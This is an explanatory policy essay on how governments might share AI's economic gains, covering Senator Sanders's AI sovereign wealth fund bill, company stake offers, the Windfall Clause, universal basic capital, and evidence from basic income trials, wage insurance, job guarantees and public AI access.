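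A unit of Norway's central bank manages the fund. The fund invests only abroad, so ministers cannot use it to rescue a local factory. It may not own more than 10% of a company's voting shares, and it publishes every holding. Parliament could abandon the 3% guideline with an ordinary vote, so the guideline has lasted mainly because the large parties support it.

Both funds began with income that the state already had a claim to, and their managers reduced risk by moving money out of oil and into thousands of companies. A fund of AI shares would instead concentrate public money in one young industry. The government would also have to take the shares from their owners, buy them, or persuade companies to give them away.

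### A 50% tax paid in stock

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would tax large AI companies in newly issued stock until a federal fund held 50% of all their shares. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more, since 50 new shares would give the fund only a third of the company. The fund would get half of each class of share, so founders could not keep control through special shares with extra votes. The company would pay no cash, but its existing owners would lose half of their stake.

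Bernie Sanders's Senate office calls this a "one-time" tax in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, but the bill also requires a company to give the fund a new share for every share it later sells to investors or gives to staff as pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half owned by the fund, raises $10 billion from new investors. The company is now worth $110 billion, of which the fund owns $55 billion, the new investors own $10 billion, and the old private owners own $45 billion, down from $50 billion. Companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead of selling shares, but borrowing is risky for a business with uncertain profits.

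Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. Half of that is $875 billion, or about $2,570 for each of 340 million Americans. A 4% payout would give each person about $103 a year. The bill sets the payout at 5% minus administrative costs, which would give each person at most $129 a year.

The total depends mostly on how many other companies pay the tax. The bill covers any company that earns more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion. Much of that value is in companies that don't build frontier models. The chipmaker Nvidia, for example, first passed $5 trillion in market value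 in October 2025.

| What the fund owns | Value per American | Yearly payment at 4% | Yearly payment at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Anthropic at $1.75 trillion | $2,570 | $103 | $129 |
| The same, after prices halve | $1,290 | $51 | $64 |
| Half of Anthropic and half of Nvidia at $5 trillion | $9,930 | $397 | $496 |
| Half of all covered companies ($7 trillion) | $20,590 | $824 | $1,029 |
| The same, after prices halve | $10,290 | $412 | $515 |

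The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) overstates the payment twelvefold, since it would be about $1,000 a year. Paying $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year and empty the fund in less than two years. Even the annual figure is probably too high, because investors set today's share prices expecting to own the profits and choose the directors. They would pay less for a company in which a public commission held half the votes.

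#### Where would the cash come from?

A fund can own valuable shares and still have little cash. The bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the obvious source of money is dividends. Private shareholders own the other half of the companies and would get the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to give the fund $350 billion. That is more than all S&P 500 companies paid in 2024. AI developers typically pay no dividends because they spend their money on computers.

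Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who devised the tax, suggest in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the fund could regularly sell shares without diluting its influence. But a fund that sold 5% of its shares each year would drop below half of the votes in the first year and own about 30% of each company after ten years.

Sanders's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. Taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but families who had come to rely on the payment would lose income when share prices fell, and Congress would probably face pressure to make up the difference.

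#### Could the tax work in practice?

Companies that also run other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business within 90 days. AT&T had about two years to carry out its court-approved break-up in the 1980s, and its local telephone companies were easier to identify than the AI inside Google's search engine. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* points out that the bill would also override company bylaws and the shareholder votes normally needed to issue stock.

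Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that a tax paid in goods is legal, citing a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect oyster shells. But Maryland took only a tenth of the empty shells, and shareholders would surely argue that taking half of a company is confiscation. Schena reports that about seven in ten Americans nevertheless supported the 50% transfer in a June survey.

### What companies have offered to give

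OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would invest both in AI companies and in the businesses that use their products, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens. The proposal, as quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, leaves policymakers and companies to decide how to finance the fund. Investing in both kinds of company is sensible, because nobody knows whether AI's profits will go to developers or to their customers.

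OpenAI's Sam Altman earlier suggested, according to Gardels, that companies above a certain size should pay 2.5% of their market value in shares each year. If the fund kept the shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after nearly three decades. By July 2026 OpenAI was discussing a one-time gift of a 5% stake to the US government, as Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports, and it hoped that other developers would do the same. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would join.

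A 5% stake in the same $14 trillion of companies would be worth $700 billion, and a 4% payout would give each American about $82 a year. This is too little to support anyone who has lost a job. The stake could still be worthwhile if the companies grew tenfold, and the government would risk none of its own money.

People were suspicious because OpenAI was discussing the gift while the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked like a "political move" to win favour. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call a voluntary deal a form of corruption, since the public might never learn what the company got in return. They also expect such deals to produce non-voting shares that a later administration could give back. A law that applied the same terms to every large developer would leave little room for private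 bargains, even if it required only a 5% stake.

The US government has already taken a stake in a technology company, acquiring 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. The shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026. However, Schena notes that income from such holdings goes back to the government without any defined purpose. Citizens have no claim to a payment from the Intel stake.

#### The Windfall Clause

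A company could instead promise a share of future profits. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that AI developers sign a binding commitment to give money away if they earned extreme profits. In its illustrative scheme, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It owes 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of gross world product, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

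World product is now roughly $120 trillion, so payments would begin at $120 billion of profit. A company that earned $200 billion would owe $0.8 billion, or ten cents for each person on Earth. One that earned $2 trillion would owe about $171 billion, or $21 each. The clause therefore insures against one company taking an enormous share of the world's income, but it would do little about a moderate rise in inequality.

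The argument for signing early is that, while nobody knows who will win, a developer with a small chance of extreme profits gives up little on average by promising to share them. It may also gain goodwill from employees and governments. The recipients could live anywhere, whereas Sanders's fund would benefit only people in the United States.

But the promise becomes expensive when the company is most powerful, so someone outside the company needs the right to enforce it. In 2019, for example, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and reserved anything above that for its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap in a restructuring in October 2025 and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company instead. That stake may be worth more than the old promise, but the company and its investors were able to renegotiate the terms after the business had become valuable.

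### Giving the shares to individuals

Universal basic capital means giving every person income-earning assets. Berggruen and Gardels argue that cash payments leave ownership as concentrated as before, while shares let poorer people benefit as the companies grow. They also think people would resent a shared stake less than a transfer from "givers" to "takers".

Governments have mostly tried this with children. Britain's Child Trust Fund, which ended for new babies in 2011, opened 6.3 million accounts. They held about £9 billion by April 2023, according to Berggruen and Gardels, who call the scheme a clear success. The government had put in only £2 billion, but part of the difference is money that families added rather than investment growth. By 2024 more than 670,000 young adults had not claimed their accounts, and those who most need the money may be the least likely to know about it.

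The United States passed a similar scheme in 2025. The government puts $1,000 into a "Trump account" for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028, and families can add more. If the investments earn 5% a year after inflation, the government's $1,000 will be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18. The accounts can hold only index funds, which buy shares in a broad range of companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes opening such accounts to more people and letting the accounts hold stakes in AI companies. It proposes public wealth funds only for a future with unprecedented unemployment.

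Much of a company's growth can happen before it sells shares to the public, and letting the accounts buy AI shares would help families share in that growth. It would also expose them to more risk and give AI companies a large group of new buyers for their stock.

The main difficulty is scale. An income of $10,000 a year from a 4% payout requires $250,000 of assets. Giving every American that much in assets would take $85 trillion, about six times the value of all the companies in Sanders's estimate. Capital accounts can supplement wages today, but could replace wages only if AI made the country far richer.

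Governments would also have to decide whether people could sell their shares. Russia gave each citizen a privatisation voucher in 1992, when inflation was very high. Many people needed money and sold their vouchers cheaply to investors and factory managers, so wide ownership lasted only briefly. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from using their shares to pay an urgent medical bill. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes a compromise in which people could cash in their claims on a public fund at a certain age or after specified life events. This would probably protect more people than unrestricted accounts, though it would feel less like ownership.

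### Would shares replace the bargaining power of work?

Some people want public ownership for reasons other than the yearly payment. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. Governments depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight in armies, and companies depend on workers who can quit or strike. If AI did most of this work, people could put much less pressure on governments and companies by refusing to cooperate.

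People could still vote, but companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and news, and governments that depended on AI revenue would have less reason to resist them. Each replacement of a person by a machine could look like an ordinary saving, so people could lose influence without an AI system rebelling or anyone planning it.

Oil states provide some evidence. The political scientist Michael Ross found in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that, since about 1980, authoritarian governments with a lot of oil had been less likely to become democracies. Norway, the most encouraging oil state, has stayed democratic, but its government still needs its citizens to work, so it doesn't show what would happen if a government didn't need them to.

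In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) say they think the argument may be too fatalistic. Almost every developed country, they note, makes large payments to people whose labour is not highly valued, including retired and disabled people, so economic usefulness is not the only basis for support. However, workers who pay for pensions expect to grow old themselves and often have parents who rely on the money, while the owners of automated companies might not expect to need public support.

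Trammell and Ho rank the proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. With a basic income, citizens influence companies only by voting for politicians. A wealth fund also gives the state shareholder rights, and it keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. Individual shares let citizens vote in the company directly. Trammell and Ho take this logic further by imagining citizens with "kill switches" that could shut down some of the machines.

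The kill switch is the only item on the list that resembles a strike. A strike works because the employer needs something that workers withhold, but when shareholders sell in protest, the company keeps running and their votes pass to the buyers. A real kill switch would be dangerous, because a hacker or an angry owner might use it to turn off a power station.

Shareholders also depend on courts to enforce their rights. A government that could ignore its voters could also cancel their shares, so public ownership cannot replace democracy as a source of power. After Governor Walker halved Alaska's dividend, for example, Alaskans could not use their ownership of the fund to force him to restore it, but in 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised larger payments.

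Public ownership could still slow the loss of influence. Dynan and colleagues note that a narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, while selling off a public stake would face larger legal and political obstacles. Public ownership could also keep a few people from becoming overwhelmingly rich, which would leave them less money to spend on politics. These benefits are greatest if the public gets its shares early. Once labour has lost most of its value, the owners of capital might be strong enough to block the transfer.

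### Can a government own AI companies and regulate them?

The best-known objection to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan comes from Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), who share his aims. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, they argue that public ownership would tie the public interest to corporate profits. A government that owned half of Nvidia would gain from selling more chips, and one that owned half of Anthropic would gain from a quick release of its next model. If a safety rule reduced Anthropic's value by 10%, the fund would lose $87.5 billion on paper. Nathan Sanders and Schneier also suspect that AI billionaires are open to the idea because they expect favourable policies to be worth more than the shares they give up.

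Nathan Sanders and Schneier cite Norway, where they say the fund's holdings have not made oil companies greener and the government's dependence on those companies has held back action on the climate. The second point has some merit, but the dependence comes mainly from taxes on Norwegian oil production and the state's majority stake in the oil company Equinor. The fund owns small stakes in foreign companies. Norway has also taxed the carbon emissions of its offshore oil industry since 1991, so dependence has not ruled out regulation.

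A more recent Norwegian decision supports them better. In November 2025, parliament suspended the fund's process for excluding companies on ethical grounds while it reviewed the rules. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared that the rules could force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies. Politicians paused a safeguard because it might reduce the fund's income, even though the fund owned only a small share of each company.

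Evidence from American environmental law suggests that regulators find it harder to punish other parts of the state. In 2016 David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found that public power plants, hospitals and water utilities broke two federal pollution laws more often than private ones and were less likely to face a penalty. The comparison with a stake in a rich technology company is loose, because these were mostly local bodies that governments owned outright, and a fine would have fallen on local taxpayers.

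Taxes create a similar conflict, which weakens the case for the alternative that Nathan Sanders and Schneier prefer. The US government already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits, and Dynan and colleagues describe such taxes as an implicit ownership stake. Owning half of what remained would raise the government's share to about 60%, while owning 5% would raise it to about 25%. By this measure, a small public stake would hardly change the government's incentives, but Sanders's plan would nearly triple its financial interest in AI profits.

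#### Ways to reduce the conflict

Non-voting shares would stop politicians from using a fund to run companies or reward allies. But the government would still have a financial reason to regulate lightly, and the public would lose a possible way to influence the companies. Bearer-Friend and Polcz therefore insist on voting shares.

Senator Sanders would separate the fund from the president. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and publish its votes, and no more than four members could come from one party. The president could remove members only for cause, although recent dismissals from other independent boards make this protection doubtful. The commission's goals would include worker welfare, public safety and financial solvency, and its directors could pursue them even if this reduced profit. The fund would therefore seek profit less aggressively than an ordinary investor, and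 voters might object if their payments were smaller as a result.

The bill also forbids the commission to use its votes in a way that coordinates the conduct of competing companies. This sensibly guards against price-fixing by an owner with half of every rival. But it could also stop the commission from making all developers delay a dangerous kind of model, and the power to do that is one of the strongest reasons to want public votes. A regulator could impose the same delay without owning any shares.

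Forward Future's *A tax system built on labor* instead proposes collecting about 1.5% in new shares every year and selling them all steadily. Applied to the $14 trillion of companies in Sanders's estimate, this would raise $210 billion a year, or about $620 per American. The government would never build up a controlling stake, and the fund would have cash to distribute. It would still collect more when share prices rose, so the conflict would shrink but not disappear.

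Spreading the investments is probably the most effective protection. If an AI company made up 2% of a fund, a rule that cut the company's value by 10% would cost the fund only 0.2%. The fund would also own banks, airlines and other businesses that a serious AI accident could damage, so its managers would have a financial reason to support good safety rules. The managers should work outside the bodies that regulate AI, as Norway's do, and the regulator's budget should not depend on the fund's returns.

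Such a fund could start small. Dynan and colleagues suggest modest purchases of shares now, or a law that would begin them automatically if capital's share of income passed a set level. A government that borrowed to buy shares would be betting that their prices would rise by more than the interest it owed, which is a good reason to limit the amount. But if it already had a fund, a manager and a tested spending rule, it could expand the fund quickly if AI profits grew, and would lose little if they didn't.

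## Should people receive cash, services, work or access to AI?

Governments can collect part of AI's gains through taxes and public funds, but they then have to choose how people receive them. Cash is quick to deliver, and researchers have tested it thoroughly, but $1,000 a month for every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. Helping people find new work is much cheaper and suits a slow change in the job market, but it fails if there are few jobs. Public services do better than cash where markets work badly, as in health care. Free access to AI costs little but doesn't cover expenses such as rent. No one has tested any of the four in an economy with little paid work.

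### What happens when people get cash

A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, without conditions. Critics mainly worry that people would stop working. Many welfare benefits discourage work because they shrink as the recipient earns more. A basic income avoids that problem, but people might still work less because they could afford more free time.

Sam Altman of OpenAI helped fund one of the largest American trials of guaranteed income, run by the nonprofit OpenResearch. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, in which 1,000 randomly chosen people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their household income averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by 40%.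 The researchers used surveys, employers' reports to state agencies and time diaries on a phone app. An unusually high 96% of participants responded to the final main survey.

The payments reduced labour market participation by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut back by about as much. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents. People spent most of the extra time on leisure, and they did not find better jobs. Their wellbeing improved in the first year, then returned to the control group's level. The money gave people more to spend and more choice about how to use their time, without making most of them idle.

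Finland tested whether people would work more if they kept their benefits after taking a job. In 2017 and 2018, the state replaced the unemployment benefit of 2,000 randomly chosen people with a basic income of €560 a month. This was worth about as much as the old benefit after tax, but recipients no longer had to look for a job, and they kept the money if they found one. Based on the average rates in Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021), *Removing Welfare Traps*, taking a job at €2,000 a month would have left someone about €690 better off under the old benefit and €1,150 better off under the basic income.

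Despite this incentive, recipients worked only 1.5 days more than the control group in the first year, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap grew to 6.6 days in the second year. However, the government tightened the rules for unemployment benefits in 2018, which affected the two groups differently, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the basic income.

Finnish recipients also reported less depression and loneliness and more trust in other people, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020). But only 31% of recipients and 20% of the control group answered the survey, and those who answered may have differed from those who did not.

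Alaska pays nearly all its residents a permanent dividend from its oil-funded investments, which leaves no control group inside the state. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) therefore uses national survey data to combine other states into a "synthetic" Alaska that resembled the real one before the payments began in 1982, then compares the two afterwards. The dividend had no detectable effect on employment, but it raised the share of Alaskans working part-time by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%.

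Jones and Marinescu suggest that people's spending created enough local jobs to offset any wish to work less. They did not measure wellbeing, but they cite a 2017 survey in which 40% of Alaskans said the dividend had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives. The average family received about $3,900 a year, roughly a third of what one person received in the OpenResearch trial. A larger payment might have reduced employment.

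A German trial that paid people €1,200 a month for three years had better results for wellbeing. More than a year after the payments ended, about 80% of the gains in wellbeing and freedom to make decisions remained, according to WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026). *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found that the payments had no effect on whether people worked. But the trial had 122 recipients, according to the German Institute for Economic Research's *The real effects of basic income*, so it could have missed a fall in work as large as the one OpenResearch found.

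Small trials also explain much of the disagreement about the American evidence. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (Economic Security Project, 2026) concludes from more than 40 pilots that cash strengthens employment, based partly on substantial rises in full-time work in nearly 60% of programmes. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) found that employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised pilots but fell by an average of 3.2 points in the four largest. The Economic Security Project campaigns for cash payments, and Corinth and Mayhew work at the free-market American Enterprise Institute. The larger pilots deserve more weight, because half of the 30 had 151 recipients or fewer, and the average pilot lost touch with 37% of its participants.

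All these results come from economies with plenty of jobs. People in the trials knew the money would stop and they would need to earn a living again. The payments also went to too few people to affect wages or require a noticeable tax increase. Alaska's dividend avoids some of these limits, but it is too small to live on. If AI did most of the work, a small fall in people's willingness to work would matter much less than whether the payment covered their needs and whether voters would keep funding it.

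### What a basic income would cost

The United States had an estimated 269.8 million adults in July 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population*. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost $3.24 trillion a year, or $3.18 trillion if about 265 million qualified. Federal revenue was $4.8 trillion in the first 11 months of the 2026 fiscal year, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The payments would take about three fifths of a year's revenue, and the government was already running a $2 trillion deficit.

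The total overstates the net transfer between people, because many would pay for their own basic income through taxes. Suppose the government funded it with a flat tax of 10.8% on a national income of $30 trillion. Someone with an income of $60,000 would pay $6,480 and receive $12,000, gaining $5,520. Someone with $200,000 would lose $9,600, and the break-even income would be about $111,000. But a tax of this size would reduce the reward for work, and none of the cash trials included such a tax.

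Replacing existing benefits would save money but leave people who need them worse off. The average retired American worker receives about $2,000 a month from Social Security, so replacing that with $1,000 a month would halve their benefit.

*Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment* (Corinth and Bandoch, 2026) argues that the payments would also reignite inflation. Some evidence supports this. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated in 2022 that American pandemic aid may have added about three percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. But the government borrowed that money when goods were scarce. A tax-funded basic income would mostly move spending from some people to others, and AI that was replacing workers on a large scale would probably also be making goods more plentiful. The worry is more justified for housing in cities that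 build little, where landlords could take part of the payment by raising rents.

### When services are better than cash

Universal basic services means giving everyone free public services that cover basic needs. Trammell and Ho describe it as a Nordic welfare state that also provides food and housing. In 2017, researchers at University College London proposed a narrower version for Britain with free local buses, basic phone and internet service, 1.5 million rent-free homes, and meals for people who could not afford enough food. They put the cost at about £42 billion a year, or 2.3% of GDP.

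Cash lets people buy what they value most, so a service needs some particular advantage over it. Trammell and Ho give three possible advantages of providing something directly:

- People might otherwise choose badly, for example by saving too little.
- Other people might benefit too, as they do when someone gets vaccinated.
- The state might be able to provide it more cheaply in bulk, as with public transport.

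Providing health care as a service has a further advantage over cash because medical needs vary so much. A year of kidney dialysis costs far more than $12,000, so paying everyone that amount would not cover treatment for a dialysis patient without insurance.

In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to allocate places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poorer Americans, which produced unusually good evidence of the insurance's effects. About two years later, the insurance had reduced the share of people who screened positive for depression by nine percentage points and almost eliminated catastrophic medical bills. It did not significantly improve blood pressure or cholesterol, so its effect on physical health was less certain.

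Providing goods directly can also lower prices. A Mexican programme randomly gave some villages boxes of food and others cash of similar value. Jesse Cunha, Giacomo De Giorgi and Seema Jayachandran found in 2019 that the boxes lowered local food prices by about 4%, while cash hardly changed them. The lower prices helped people who bought food but hurt local farmers and shopkeepers who sold it. For housing, the equivalent would be to build more homes instead of giving people more money to bid for existing ones.

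The best-known supporters of basic services include the British writers Anna Coote and Andrew Percy. Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, lists childcare, elder care and health care funded by wealth taxes among the ways to share AI's gains, as quoted in Knight (2026), *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*. These services would also employ many people in jobs where customers may prefer a human. But a government cannot quickly build clinics or train nurses, and people who dislike the free service may not be able to afford another.

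### Helping people find or keep work

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. Under an American scheme for workers displaced by foreign trade, someone whose pay fell from $45,000 to $37,000 a year could receive up to half the difference, or $4,000 a year, for two years. Only workers aged 50 or older qualified, so researchers could compare people just above and below that age.

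*Wage Insurance* (2024), a post by three economists on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, covers 76,500 workers. Those eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job in the first two years and earned over $18,000 more in total over four years, not counting the subsidy. The scheme paid for itself through higher taxes and lower unemployment benefits. Part of the early gain may have arisen because the younger workers used for comparison had to retrain to receive their benefits, which kept some of them out of work. Hyman, Kovak and colleagues found in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (2021) that wage insurance and training might have similar long-run effects in Virginia. A national scheme could lead employers to offer lower wages, knowing that the government would make up part of the difference.

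Retraining has a mixed record. In a large federal trial that began in 2011, funding training on top of other job-search help did not clearly raise earnings over the next 30 months. Programmes that screen applicants and train them for particular industries have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of such programmes in 2022 and found earnings gains of more than a tenth.

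The most direct evidence about AI comes from *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), which compared people who had federally funded training with similar people who received only help with their job search. Among workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022 to 2024. People were not randomly assigned to training, so those who chose it may have been more determined, which would exaggerate the benefit. Most of the gain came from moving to occupations less exposed to AI, so it could disappear if AI became good at those too.

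Many workers exposed to AI may need little help. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* finds that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million most exposed workers are in occupations whose workers are relatively well placed to change jobs. Another 6.1 million are poorly placed. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost about $73 billion a year, or 2% of the cost of a universal payment. But the government would have to identify them, and some people outside the group would lose their jobs too.

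#### Guaranteed jobs and shorter hours

Under a job guarantee, the government employs anyone who wants work. Representative Ayanna Pressley has proposed locally run jobs at $25 an hour or more, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). A full-time job at $25 an hour would cost $52,000 a year in wages, so five million jobs would cost $260 billion, plus supervisors and equipment. The scheme might attract many more people than that, because that wage is above the American median, which was $23.80 an hour in May 2024.

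India's rural job guarantee shows that such a scheme can also help people through the private labour market. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found that a randomised reform to make the scheme work better raised poor households' earnings by 14%, mostly because private employers paid more and hired more. An employer has to offer better pay when workers have an alternative, but this works only while the employer still needs workers.

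Shorter hours could share the remaining work among more people. In a 2025 study of 141 organisations in six countries, nearly 2,900 employees moved to a four-day week without losing pay, and they reported less burnout and more job satisfaction. The organisations had volunteered, so they probably expected the change to suit them. It is more doubtful that shorter hours create jobs. Jennifer Hunt (1999) found no sign that German industries employed more people after cutting their standard working week. If weekly pay stays the same, each hour of human work becomes more expensive, which gives employers another reason to automate.

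### Can policy replace what a job provides besides pay?

In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large factory had closed. Unemployed villagers had more free time but used the library less and lost track of their days. Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a daily routine, contact with others, a shared purpose, status and regular activity.

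A trial in a refugee camp in Bangladesh tested whether work has benefits beyond pay. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) randomly offered some Rohingya refugees paid work and gave others a similar amount of cash without work. The work improved people's mental wellbeing much more than the cash did, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay. But the refugees had almost nothing else to do, so people elsewhere might miss their jobs less than this result suggests.

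In 2020, Austria began testing a job guarantee in Marienthal for people who had been unemployed for a long time. Participants helped choose or design their jobs, such as renovating furniture and maintaining public gardens. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that the jobs improved participants' income, social status, daily routine and sense of shared purpose, but not their physical health. The trial shows that public jobs can provide some of what Jahoda described, but it had only a few dozen participants in one small town, so it doesn't show that a government could create millions of equally worthwhile jobs.

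Cash provides some of the same benefits. WU Vienna reports that German recipients felt more in control of their lives and found them more meaningful, partly because they knew they could leave a bad job. That freedom would matter less to people without jobs.

Social standing also depends on what other people expect. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with life when they officially retired, although their daily lives had hardly changed. They no longer felt they ought to be working. If most people lost their jobs, the stigma of unemployment might fade in the same way, but this could take a generation. In the meantime, governments could support sports clubs, volunteering and adult education, which provide company and routine without being presented as jobs.

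### Access to AI

Governments can also provide access to AI itself. Public supercomputers, such as Britain's £225 million Isambard-AI, help universities train their own models, but most people have no use for one.

A publicly built model can reach more people. In December 2023, Singapore announced a S$70 million programme (about US$52 million) to develop language models for Southeast Asia. Its SEA-LION models are free to download and work in languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, which American developers have less commercial reason to prioritise. The programme adapts AI to local needs on a small budget for this industry. However, several versions build on models that Google, Meta or Alibaba released, so the programme depends on foreign companies continuing to publish their models.

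The government could instead buy every American adult a chatbot subscription. At the full price of $20 a month, this would cost about $65 billion a year, or 2% of the cost of the basic income. In May 2026, Altman told The Atlantic that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough, and he now favours public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", as Knight reports. Under his version of universal basic compute, each person would own a share of AI computing power to use, sell or give away. The right to sell the share would make it a form of income, though its value would fall if computing became cheaper. Without that right, it would be closer to a public service.

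Giving people access to AI may not be enough to help those who need it most. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave an AI business adviser based on GPT-4 to a randomly chosen half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. The adviser made no difference on average, because the stronger businesses did about 15% better and the weaker ones about 8% worse. Today's models give better advice, but people still have to judge which advice suits their business. In Nigeria, students who used AI with a teacher's guidance in an after-school programme gained about 0.3 standard deviations on a test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills. The comparison students had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching time.

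### What countries without large AI firms could receive

*Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* (Mureithi, 2026) lists Kenya, India, Nigeria and the Philippines among the countries where many people do outsourced office work, such as customer service and data work, that AI could replace. If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, the Philippines loses wages and the taxes on them, while the bank and its AI supplier gain profits that the Philippines generally cannot tax.

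These countries can still tax what their own residents buy. Kenya introduced a 1.5% tax on foreign companies' digital sales in 2021 and replaced it at the end of 2024 with one that amounts to 3% of sales. But neither a sales tax nor Kenya's digital tax would reach the bank's savings in Manila, because the bank buys its AI in the United States. A poor country that spends little on AI would also raise little money.

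Direct payments from abroad could do more. Since 2018, the charity GiveDirectly has been paying adults in some Kenyan villages about $22.50 a month, and has promised to do so for 12 years. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that the payments had not reduced how much people worked overall, although many had moved from wage labour to running their own businesses. This is the best evidence for sharing gains across borders, because the money came from outside, lasted for years and reached whole villages. Paying the same amount to each of the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty would cost about $216 billion a year, slightly more than rich countries gave in official aid in 2024.

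Current proposals are much smaller. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries build AI skills and computing power. That is less than 50 cents per person in low- and middle-income countries. A commitment like the Windfall Clause could provide much more, but only if a company made extreme profits and kept its promise.

Free open-weight models are the most valuable thing these countries already receive. A Kenyan hospital can run one without paying the developer, though it needs computers, electricity and someone to maintain the system. But a free model does not replace the wages of a dismissed call-centre worker, and the governments of AI-producing countries have little domestic political reason to replace them. Countries that depend on outsourced office work therefore have the strongest reason to negotiate early, while foreign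 AI companies still want their customers, data and data-centre sites.

### Slow change and sudden job loss

Andrea Nahles, the head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 German jobs over 15 years and a similar number of new ones to appear (Mureithi, 2026, *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income*). The losses would average about 53,000 a year in a country with roughly 46 million workers. Wage insurance and training for specific industries suit this kind of change, because most people who lose a job could find another. Corinth and Bandoch also favour training, along with apprenticeships and work incentives. Better public services are worth having however fast jobs change, but a government needs to start on them years before people depend on them.

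If millions of people lost their jobs within a year or two, cash would be the only option that could reach them in time. In spring 2020, the US government sent more than 80 million pandemic payments within about a month of authorising them. It would be hard to create even one million useful public jobs that quickly, and training takes months and may not lead to a job. A temporary payment to people who had lost work would cost much less than a universal one, and the government could extend it if jobs did not return.

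Knight similarly quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that long-term income support, perhaps a basic income, will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Elon Musk goes further and predicts a "universal high income". In Germany, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has suggested that a basic income could cushion the disruption, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz, who was long cautious about the idea, now says it deserves serious consideration.

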